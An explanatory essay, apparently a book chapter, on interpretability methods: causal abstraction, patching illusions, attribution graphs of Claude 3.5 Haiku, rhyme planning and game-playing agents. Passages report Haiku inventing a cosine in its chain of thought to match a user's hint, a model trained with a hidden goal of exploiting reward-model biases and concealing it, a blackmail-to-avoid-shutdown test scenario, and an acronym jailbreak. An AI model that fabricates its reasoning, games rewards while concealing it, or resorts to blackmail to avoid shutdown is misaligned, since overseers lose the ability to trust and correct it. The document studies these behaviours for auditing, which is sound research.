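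In ordinary multiple-choice questions, certain attention heads attend to the option marked as correct and pass its letter to later layers. With the harmful framing, these heads often attended more to the incorrect option, so the problem arose before or within them. If the model had selected the right answer and a later layer had reversed it, the heads would still have attended mostly to the correct option.

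The remaining explanation was that something interfered with the heads' attention. The researchers found a feature they call "refuse and redirect", which in other conversations is active when the model detects harm and offers an alternative. Suppressing this feature everywhere raised accuracy to 93 per cent. That could have restored the answers in many ways, but the researchers got the same result when they suppressed the feature only in the queries of some middle-layer heads.

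To test whether "refuse and redirect" worked against the feature for correct answers, the researchers calculated how strongly pairs of features affected attention in one of the heads, and compared the results with 1,000 random pairs. "Refuse and redirect" had a negligible interaction with the correct-answer feature but a strongly negative one with features for harmful content, 3.4 standard deviations below the average. The heads apparently attend less to text that the model has registered as harmful, which can leave the correct option with less attention than the incorrect one.

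This account is incomplete, because suppressing the harm feature on the correct option should also have restored the answers but did not do so consistently. Strengthening that feature on the incorrect option did raise accuracy, to 81 per cent. The researchers suggest that information about harm may be spread over many features and layers, and note that the part of the activations their features fail to reconstruct also interacts with "refuse and redirect". They do not describe adding "refuse and redirect" to harmless questions, so the evidence that most of the errors depended on it is stronger than the evidence that it is enough to cause them. The base model, before the training that turned it into an assistant, scored 100 per cent even with the harmful statements. Anthropic presents this as preliminary work, like results shared at a lab meeting.

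### When does a network implement an algorithm?

The Anthropic researchers described their mechanism in words, but there is also a formal standard, called causal abstraction, for saying that a network implements a particular algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a common language that would keep interpretability researchers from telling "just-so" stories.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the standard with a task from psychology. A subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both differ. One algorithm for this uses two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if it does not, B₂ does the same for the second pair, and the answer C is 1 if B₁ = B₂. A network N implements an algorithm A if some translation τ turns the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables so that

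τ(Run(Nᵢ)) = Run(A_ω(i))

for every intervention i in a chosen set. Run gives the values that result from running the system, and ω(i) is the change to the algorithm that corresponds to i. So changing the network and then translating the result must give the same values as making the corresponding change to the algorithm.

Suppose a small network has the hidden units max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are numbers standing for the first pair of objects. The two units are equal only when the pair matches, so together they can represent B₁, the algorithm's variable for whether the first pair matches. Two more units do the same for B₂ and the second pair. When the first pair matches and the second does not, the algorithm's answer is 0. If we replace B₂ with its value from an input whose second pair matches, the answer becomes 1. If the network implements the algorithm, copying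 the two corresponding hidden units from that input must also change the network's output to 1.

This is an activation patch with a precise prediction of the result. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps for which the network gives the algorithm's answer. This standard can distinguish some machines that behave identically, such as the two formulas for comparing bits, because only one of them computes a product that can be changed.

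A trained network rarely keeps each variable in its own neurons. Distributed alignment search therefore learns a rotation of the activation vector, swaps some of the rotated coordinates between two runs, and rotates the result back. Training adjusts the rotation, but not the network, until the swaps give the answers the algorithm predicts. In a network that had learned the task with pairs, researchers could not match B₁ and B₂ to separate groups of neurons, but found them after a rotation.

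### Patches that open a new route

A search that selects directions for their effect on the output may find one that the network does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues show how with a network that has three hidden units and simply returns its input x:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Without patching, only the third unit determines the output. The first also holds x but has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0, though changing it would change the output. Patching from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units, changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly what the network gives for input 5. The patch doesn't change the third unit; it uses the difference in the first unit to make the second nonzero.

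The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The model had to supply the last word of sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go shopping and John then hands a drink to someone. Earlier work had traced how the model picks "Mary". Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 send a signal about the position of the repeated name, and later heads use it to attend to the other name. The feed-forward part of layer 8 contributes little, and patching all of it increased the preference for the right name by 8 per cent instead of reducing it. Yet patching a single direction within it, found by distributed alignment search, removed 46.7 per cent of that preference.

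To check this direction, they deleted the part that the layer's output weights ignore, which cannot affect the model. If the direction represented a genuine variable, this should have made little difference, but the effect fell to 13.5 per cent. A direction in the residual stream, where the signal should pass, removed 140.7 per cent of the preference, so on average the model favoured the wrong name. It still removed 127.5 per cent after a similar deletion.

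Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. A genuine representation may well have a part that the next layer ignores, so finding such a part is not enough to dismiss it. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in their toy network, since rotating its hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal. In GPT-2, however, a similar rotation would have to mix activations from different components. Patching the whole layer also had almost no effect there, even though patching one direction within it did. I think this mismatch is better evidence of an illusion than the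 presence of an ignored part.

### Backup components

Ablation can also miss a real cause. Makelov and colleagues cite work on large language models in which ablating one component activated later ones that are normally dormant. Suppose an attention head adds 2.0 to the preference for opening the file, and a backup adds 1.5 only when that head adds nothing. Ablating the head lowers the preference by just 0.5, even though the head added 2.0 in the original run.

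Path patching can expose this by removing the head's contribution while holding later components at their original values, so the backup cannot compensate and the full 2.0 disappears. Ablating the head and the backup together also works, but the researcher has to find the backup first. Ordinary ablation still correctly shows that disabling that head alone would do little to stop the agent from opening the file.

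### Several circuits for one network

Several different explanations of a network can all score perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. They deleted parts of this network, ran what was left on its own, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 interpretations that assigned logic gates to its units consistently with their activations.

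They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms had mappings with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, 159 in total. Causal tests on the network therefore left the ambiguity too, so it does not come only from running a circuit in isolation.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. In practice, researchers select a circuit using a particular set of examples, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing them with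 equivalent examples can produce a substantially different circuit.

According to Méloux and colleagues, several explanations may serve equally well if the aim is to predict or control a network. A developer who wants to stop the office agent from ignoring the file, for example, may need to find only one state that reliably changes its choice. But someone who says that the agent searched because it judged the file out of date is ruling out other explanations, and needs evidence against them. For such claims, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and justify leaving out any component. They do not show that these criteria would leave exactly one explanation. They also studied only tiny networks, and nobody has counted the alternative explanations in a large language model.

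### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Causal abstraction depends on which translations between network and algorithm are permissible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no restriction at all, any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof makes some further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
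- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- Every output is reachable from some activation at every layer.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

If every input produces a unique activation, an unrestricted translation can map the activation back to the input, compute what the algorithm would output after a swap, and select an activation that produces that output. The translation then computes the answer instead of the network, much as the programmers worked out the replies for Block's conversation machine.

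The problem also appeared in experiments. With a flexible, non-linear translation, language models with random weights, which could not do the task, reached near-perfect interchange-intervention accuracy on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Linear translations reached near-perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and during training their accuracy roughly followed the model's own ability at the task. The non-linear translation failed when the test sentences used names absent from its training data.

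Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but keep the definition. They argue that an unrestricted translation gives control over the network, but that not every true claim that a network implements an algorithm is a good explanation. A good explanation should predict what the system will do in new cases. If a child judges pairs of shapes and faces by the algorithm above, the child should also be able to judge pairs of arrows, and failure would count against the explanation. A translation that stops working when the names change fails this kind of test. They also see some reason to prefer linear translations, which may be closer to how networks store information, but they do not treat linearity as a general rule.

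Sutter and colleagues show in *Parasite Features* that a linear map can still give a misleading result. They added a linear transformation of just two coordinates to a rotation, and could then make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether a model preferred a singular or plural verb, although English has no such rule. The combined map had joined a direction that distinguishes gender to an unrelated direction that changes the verb.

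A more plausible case was addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers had proposed that the model might use a variable for carrying the one, so that removing the carry from 27 + 64 would change its answer from 91 to 81. The method found a plane in the activations where patches had this effect. But removing the plane lowered accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random planes left it at about 99.1. The state was therefore sufficient to control the answer but not necessary for getting it right. Backup components could partly explain that result, so the researchers also examined how activations were arranged in the plane. Moving an activation in one direction changed the answer, but sums with and without a carry differed in a perpendicular direction. In genuine subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that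 produced their own verb forms.

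## Can the whole route from prompt to output be drawn?

An attribution graph is a diagram of how the features active on one prompt contributed to each other and to a single output token. Researchers work it out backwards from that token, which for the office agent would be the one that names the web-search tool. Unlike the causal tests so far, this method doesn't require them to choose in advance which internal state to change. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

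### Imitating the feed-forward layers

Feed-forward layers are the main obstacle to drawing the whole route, because each of the many units behind a feature applies its own nonlinear function. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda therefore explored transcoders, which are wide networks with few active units, trained to imitate a feed-forward layer. A transcoder predicts the layer's output from its input, so its features can stand in for a step of the computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder uses an activation's features to rebuild that same activation.

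Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that feed-forward layer and all later ones. If xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, the feature activations aₗ and the imitated output ŷₗ are

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁,ₗ a₁ + D₂,ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗ,ₗ aₗ

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns 0. Training adjusts the matrices E and D to bring ŷₗ close to the real output at every layer, with a penalty for using many features.

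Letting features write to several layers makes the graphs shorter. On the puzzle "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a separate transcoder for each layer produced a path of length seven where "Copenhagen" features only activated more "Copenhagen" features. A cross-layer transcoder collapsed that path into features at layer 1.

A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of all the feed-forward layers. For a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts, which were limited to those the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence. For Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent and used an average of 235 features per token.

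A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. They record the attention weights and normalisation divisors from the original run and hold them fixed. At each layer and position, they also add an error node, which supplies the difference between the original model's output there and the replacement's. These changes guarantee that the local replacement model gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models compute the output in the same way.

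### Edges, paths and pruning

The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. With attention and normalisation frozen, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The edge from a source s to a target t is

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the source's activation and w(s→t) is its linear effect on the target: how much the target's input rises for each unit of the source, counting only routes that pass through no other feature. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold.

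Suppose the graph for the office agent's search has three nodes: a feature for the file name, a feature for "out of date" and the logit for searching the web.

| Source | Target | Source's activation | Linear effect | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File name | Out of date | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Out of date | Search logit | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| File name | Search logit | 2 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

The file name's direct contribution to the search logit is −0.5. Its indirect contribution is 2 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.5, so its total contribution is 1.0. Someone who looked only at the direct edge would conclude that the file name discouraged the search.

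The sums hold only near the original run. If the "out of date" feature has a threshold of 2, halving the file name's activation reduces the feature's input to 1.5 and switches it off. The logit then falls to −0.25, although the graph's linear arithmetic predicts 0.5.

Real graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts, so the next step is pruning. The method replaces every edge with its absolute value, rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and puts them in a matrix M. The influence of one node on another over paths of every length is then

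M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

In the example, "out of date" has an influence of 0.75 on the search logit, and the file name has an influence of 0.25 + 1 × 0.75 = 1. Default pruning typically removes about 90 per cent of the nodes and loses 20 per cent of the explained behaviour.

The remaining graph often has hundreds of nodes. Researchers label the features and group those that play the same role on this prompt into supernodes. For example, one prompt activated three features for the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter, D, mattered.

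The finished diagram is a hypothesis about the original model, which researchers test by suppressing or strengthening a supernode in that model. They often set features to the negative of their original values, a stronger intervention than removing them. Their technique prevents knock-on effects within the layers they alter, so feature changes in those layers match the graph's direct effects by construction. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

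### Case studies from March 2025

Haiku completed the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The answer alone doesn't show whether the model recalled Texas and then its capital, or had memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both routes. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin", and direct edges also ran from "Dallas" to "Austin".

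Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and made the model name other state capitals. The researchers then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, though some required injecting the new features more strongly.

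A model writing rhyming poetry could pick the rhyming word before starting a line, or only on reaching the last word. After a line ending in "grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like", through features that are active before comparisons.

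The researchers suppressed both candidates and injected a feature for "green" at one position after another. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit" there, the model rewrote the line so that it led naturally to "habit". In 25 randomly chosen poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in the injected word 70 per cent of the time. Some of those lines no longer rhymed. One poem, for example, followed "gentle light" with "verdant green". The injections show that such features can control how a line ends, but not that Haiku plans every line. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied.

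In the case closest to the earlier experiments with hints, Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. Haiku cannot compute that cosine directly, and the user said they had worked out an answer of 4 by hand. Haiku's chain of thought gave the cosine as 0.8, as if it had calculated it. The graph traced the 0.8 back to the user's 4 and the coming multiplication by 5, so the model had divided 4 by 5 to get a cosine that would lead to the suggested answer.

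Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the number in the hint, the chain of thought consistently arrived at the new number. In a similar problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the model got the right answer whatever the user suggested. As in the earlier experiments, changing the hint would have been enough to show that the model depended on it. The graph also showed that the model's method was division, but it could not show why the model used the hint at all.

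The model's account of its own arithmetic was also wrong. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Haiku described adding the ones and carrying the 1. The graph instead had one route that estimated the size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected if it had added 6 to 6.

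The last case study concerned a model with a goal that its trainers had planted. They had trained it on invented documents about biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. Its outputs had quirks that look unrelated. When writing a poem, it added a verse about the poem itself. It advised calling 9-1-1 after listing law schools, and suggested chocolate for soup. The model also exploited biases it had never been rewarded for exploiting, and this behaviour suggested that the quirks had a common cause.

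The graphs connected the quirks through features for reward-model biases. One of these features was active in all 100 short prompts formatted as a conversation with an assistant, but in only one of them without that formatting. Suppressing the group of features reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48 to 12 per cent. Mentions of 9-1-1 fell from 42 to 6 per cent, and reminders to vote, another of the biases, fell from 56 per cent to none.

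Chocolate, by contrast, got most of its support from ordinary recipe features, which suggests that training had also created a direct habit. But suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". This test was easier than a real audit because the researchers knew the goal and the data for their transcoder included the invented documents.

### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their case studies from the successes.

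Many failures come from freezing attention. When asked what year the Second World War ended, Haiku chose option B, 1945. The graph had an edge from "B" in the question to "B" in the answer, but it didn't show how the model had picked that option.

Freezing attention can reverse the result of a test. One prompt got Haiku to spell out a dangerous request from the initials of harmless words. Haiku began to comply, then refused when it started a new sentence. With attention frozen, suppressing the "new sentence" features made Haiku refuse directly. When attention could respond to the suppression, Haiku kept complying.

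Where the transcoder's imitation is poor, the route can be traced back only as far as an error node. In one representative graph from the 18-layer model, about 61 per cent of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens through features, and the rest began at error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the share from the tokens was 37 per cent. When a request for malicious software was written in jumbled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the jumbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not find out what had triggered the refusal.

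The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the output. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default and that familiar names suppress. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, the researchers had to compare that question with one about an invented Michael Batkin. If the relevant features are active, a single graph may be enough. In one Anthropic example, a prompt cast Haiku as a preschool student, and Haiku said it didn't know the square root of 27. Features for small children activated features for role-playing as a child, which strengthened the "I don't know" response. Without that persona, Haiku gave the correct answer.

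Long prompts make every part of this harder. At 235 active features per token, a 10,000-token transcript would have 2.35 million active features and trillions of possible edges. *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a 2025 review on Neuronpedia by researchers from five organisations, lists graphs for contexts thousands of tokens long as an open problem.

A complete and readable graph could still describe the wrong mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues checked for this by ablating features in the original model and comparing the effects with the graphs' predictions. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, which is good but far from exact. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies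 grew considerably over further layers.

Some of the mismatch may come from features that write across layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that a cross-layer transcoder can turn a computation with several steps into a sum of single steps. Suppose a network first computes whether a and b are both 1, then whether that result and c are both 1. A transcoder could use a single early feature, max(0, a + b + c − 2), and write its value directly to the later layer. The output is right for every input, but the intermediate result is missing from the route. Common penalties on the number of active features can encourage this. Because this distortion hides steps, it probably didn't create the "Texas" step in the Dallas graph. The swap to California also supports that step independently.

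### Explaining where attention goes

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added much of the missing information about attention. Before the softmax, a head's score for attending from one position to another depends on the product of the two residual-stream vectors, with a matrix W between them. If the features at the first position have activations aᵢ and directions vᵢ, and those at the second have bⱼ and uⱼ, the score is

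Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢᵀ W uⱼ)

plus terms for biases and errors. Each pair of features thus has its own contribution. Another calculation, called head loadings, measures how much each head contributed to an edge in the graph, so that researchers know which heads to examine.

For the question about the war, the important heads responded to "correct answer" features on the option 1945. Weakening these features on 1945 and adding them to a wrong option changed the model's choice. The researchers traced the "correct answer" features partway back, to features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error nodes obscured the rest of the path.

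The researchers also used the method to study how Haiku correctly said that a banana is yellow and denied that it is red. Some attention heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour matched it, and others when it did not. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads was enough to change the answer from yes to no. The same heads appeared to distinguish correct from incorrect sums. The researchers had expected Haiku to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

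These graphs use sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders, so their edges through feed-forward layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being traced. They also explain an attention head's score for one position better than they explain why that position scored higher than the others.

### Do other models plan their rhymes?

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced an open-source library for making and testing attribution graphs, with an interface on Neuronpedia. The Neuronpedia review counted more than 7,000 graphs made there and reported that several groups had reproduced many of the original findings on small open models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, which accepts images as well as text.

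Researchers have studied rhyme planning most closely. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for planning. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model both to produce that word (forward planning) and to write a context that suits it (backward planning). They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

In a simple test, models continued the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where they needed to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". Only the largest model chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it. Removing features for the planned word made "an" less likely. Multiplying those features by five on examples that models had got wrong made "an" much more likely. The effect was much weaker when the researchers froze all other features, so the features for the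 planned word acted partly through intermediate steps.

Couplets gave a different result. Steering the larger models at the end of the first line towards a new rhyme produced that rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. The models planned forward, but showed little sign of planning backward by choosing earlier words that led up to the rhyme. Under the same steering, they were just as likely to reach the new rhyme from the beginning of their original line.

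A model can hold information about a coming rhyme without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the rhyme from activations at the line break in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, more easily in larger ones, but activation patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information. In the other models, the rhyme continued to depend on the word at the end of the previous line. Five attention heads accounted for about 90 per cent of the transfer of rhyme information to the line break in Gemma-3-27B.

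Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated the position-by-position steering experiment on open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. As in Haiku, steering worked at one position, but that position was next to the rhyme, not at the line break. Steering in random directions also had most of its effect there, though the effect was much smaller. Injecting a word at the line break, before a version of Gemma had written any of the next line, made the model start the line with that word in 703 of 720 cases but did not redirect the rhyme.

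These tests used features chosen for the words they promote, so they could have missed a plan that takes another form. Jacopin also replaced the entire state at the line break, at every layer, with the state from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. In Gemma 2 2B, the new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. This difference could easily be due to chance.

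None of this refutes the finding on Haiku, a much larger model that outside researchers lack the access to test. But it does mean that a model's ability to rhyme is poor evidence that it plans, and so is a probe's ability to predict the rhyme in advance.

### From one graph to many

A graph records only one calculation, like a log of a program's steps on one input, which does not reveal the whole program. The Neuronpedia review notes that a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Transcoders may also break up a structure that is visible only across many inputs. For example, other research suggests that models place numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, but the graphs contain separate features for different combinations of digits.

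Fully annotating one graph by hand takes a researcher one to two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had GPT-5 mini label and group the features instead, for about 5 to 60 cents a graph. It found a group for the unnamed state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Suppressing these groups in Gemma-2-2B made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to recover the known structure.

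They also searched without a particular hypothesis. A language model rated 1,000 graphs for Wikipedia sentences and selected ten, two of which the researchers found interesting. In one, Gemma completed a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North" with "Fork". River features were active although the text had not mentioned water, and when the model continued, it named a fork of the Flathead River. The graph suggests planning, but given the work on rhymes, an intervention would be needed to confirm it.

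Labels can also fail to show which of several similar features matters. In May 2026, Anthropic reported on two features with nearly the same descriptions that were both active on a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the second did not change it. Their effects differed because the first connects to later features for naming colours, and the second to later features for the numerical codes that represent colours in software. When the model was asked for the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed its answer to the code for blue.

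Finding these connections takes more than reading the transcoder's weights, because many features with a large weight between them are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues had proposed a correction called target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA. For a source i and a target j with a direct weight Vᵢⱼ, it is

E[aᵢ aⱼ] / E[aⱼ] × Vᵢⱼ

where E is an average over many texts. A weight of 5 between features that never occur together gives 0. A weight of 0.1 gives 0.4 if the source has strength 4 whenever the target is active.

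The Anthropic researchers tested whether knowing the words a feature promotes and its most important connections helps predict the effect of steering it. They took ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, steering only one of the features changed the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means Claude always ranked the right feature first, and random ordering would average 0.5. Given only the texts that most activate each feature, Claude scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the promoted words and the connections improved the score to 0.355.

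Researchers then used the connections between features to examine several related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. They tested these features in a fictional scenario where the model could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing someone. The model normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to blackmail anyone. Only one feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing it. That feature was also the only one that made the model resort to blackmail when strengthened.

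## What has tracing found in agents that play games?

An attribution graph explains one calculation of a large model, often only partly. Agents that play simple games offer a better chance of a full explanation, because their networks can be small and researchers can test them on any position they set up.

### An agent small enough for arithmetic

*Decision Transformer Interpretability* (Bloom and Colognese, 2023) studies an agent that has to reach a green goal square while balls move around at random. The agent can turn left, turn right or step forward, and walking into a ball or a wall ends the game with a reward of −1. It is a decision transformer, which learns to imitate recorded games and takes a target reward as part of its input. It heads for the goal when the target is 0.9, but when the target is −1 it keeps away from the goal and stops avoiding the balls.

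The network has one layer with two attention heads. The researchers left out the normalisation steps, so that the contributions of its components to the logits simply add up. The game describes each square by an object code and a colour code, and for the square directly ahead the input layer adds

0.27 × object − 0.742 × colour

to the preference for stepping forward over turning right.

| Square ahead | Object code | Colour code | Contribution to stepping forward |
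|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 |
| Ball | 6 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 1.42 |

This sum keeps the agent out of walls but slightly favours walking into a ball, which one of the attention heads prevents. The token for the target reward pushes the agent forward. When something stands on the square ahead, the head attends less to that token and more to the description of the surroundings, which lowers the forward logit if the object code is high. When the researchers replaced this head's output with its average, the agent walked into balls even with a target of 0.9.

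The object codes may also explain why earlier versions of the agent avoided the goal as well as the balls. A ball's code is three quarters of the goal's, so a network that learned to avoid high codes would avoid both. Bloom and Colognese describe their analysis as a proof of concept, not rigorous evidence. They chose training settings that favoured an interpretable network and could not fully explain why the agent tends to go round the grid clockwise.

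### Objects on the screen

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, trained a larger network on CoinRun, the platform game in which other agents later ran past a moved coin. Each of its five convolutional layers produces a stack of grids called channels, and each number in a grid describes one region of the screen. The network has no memory. It outputs a probability for each of nine actions, along with a value, which is roughly an estimate of the chance of completing the level.

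The researchers used integrated gradients to score each activation in the third layer, instead of each pixel, by its contribution to the value. They then reduced the channels to a few combinations that accounted for most of the scores. They labeled each combination by looking at the screens on which it was most active. Some combinations responded to coins, others to buzzsaws or to enemies moving left.

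The agent failed about 1 level in 200, and the researchers could usually work out why. In one case, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent had no memory, so it drifted too far towards the saw. The researchers also found errors that didn't affect the agent's actions. The value once jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single frame because a yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin feature. In another frame it fell from 94 to 85 per cent, mainly because the crouching agent activated the buzzsaw feature.

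To test their labels, they edited the weights so that the next layer could no longer read a feature's direction v. This has the same effect as replacing each activation vector h with

h′ = h − (v·h / ‖v‖²) v

They ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and counted the failures by cause:

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
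| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits were well targeted, allowing for the fact that enemies can change direction. But making buzzsaws invisible harmed the agent's performance far more than removing the buzzsaw feature did, so the network must have other ways of detecting them. Repeated editing got the agent only about halfway to complete blindness to buzzsaws before it harmed other abilities.

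Networks trained on more levels had more interpretable features. Two researchers rated the features and, on average, judged about 20 per cent interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels and 84 per cent in those trained on 100,000. The ratings were subjective, and the raters could sometimes guess which network they were looking at. Still, the networks trained on 100 levels also completed only about 63 per cent of new levels, compared with 99 per cent for those trained on 100,000, so they had probably memorised much of what they did.

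Finding a feature that detects coins does not prove that the agent pursues coins. Every level ends with both a coin and a long wall. Hilton and colleagues point out that a network could add 1 point to its value estimate for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, with much the same result. To try to determine what an agent pursues, researchers can move the coin or look for the goal inside the network.

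### A goal that researchers could move

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for a goal inside a network with 3.5 million parameters. Langosco and colleagues had trained the network to find cheese in mazes, always with the cheese in the top-right part. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

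The researchers could partly predict the agent's choice without looking inside its network. In about 5,000 mazes, three distances between the cheese, the corner and the square where the two routes part predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. Always predicting that it would was right 71.4 per cent of the time. The distances did not show how the network represents the cheese, or whether anyone could change the agent's goal by intervening inside the network.

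A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid. The researchers identified by eye 11 channels that were active at the position of the cheese, then tested them with activation patching in 200 mazes. Copying in the channels' values from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the most likely action where the routes split in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent when the values came from a different maze with the cheese in the same place. The channels therefore affect the action mainly through the cheese's position, but evidently carry other information too.

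The researchers then moved the goal without moving the cheese. They set one of the layer's 32,768 activations to 5.5, and the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, they took the direct path to a target square and calculated the geometric mean of the action probabilities along it:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

For three steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, the result is 0.65. Editing one channel gave an average of 0.647 over the squares of 13-by-13 mazes, and editing all eleven gave 0.695. Even the higher figure means limited control, since at a steady 0.695 per step the agent would walk a ten-step path without a detour less than 3 per cent of the time.

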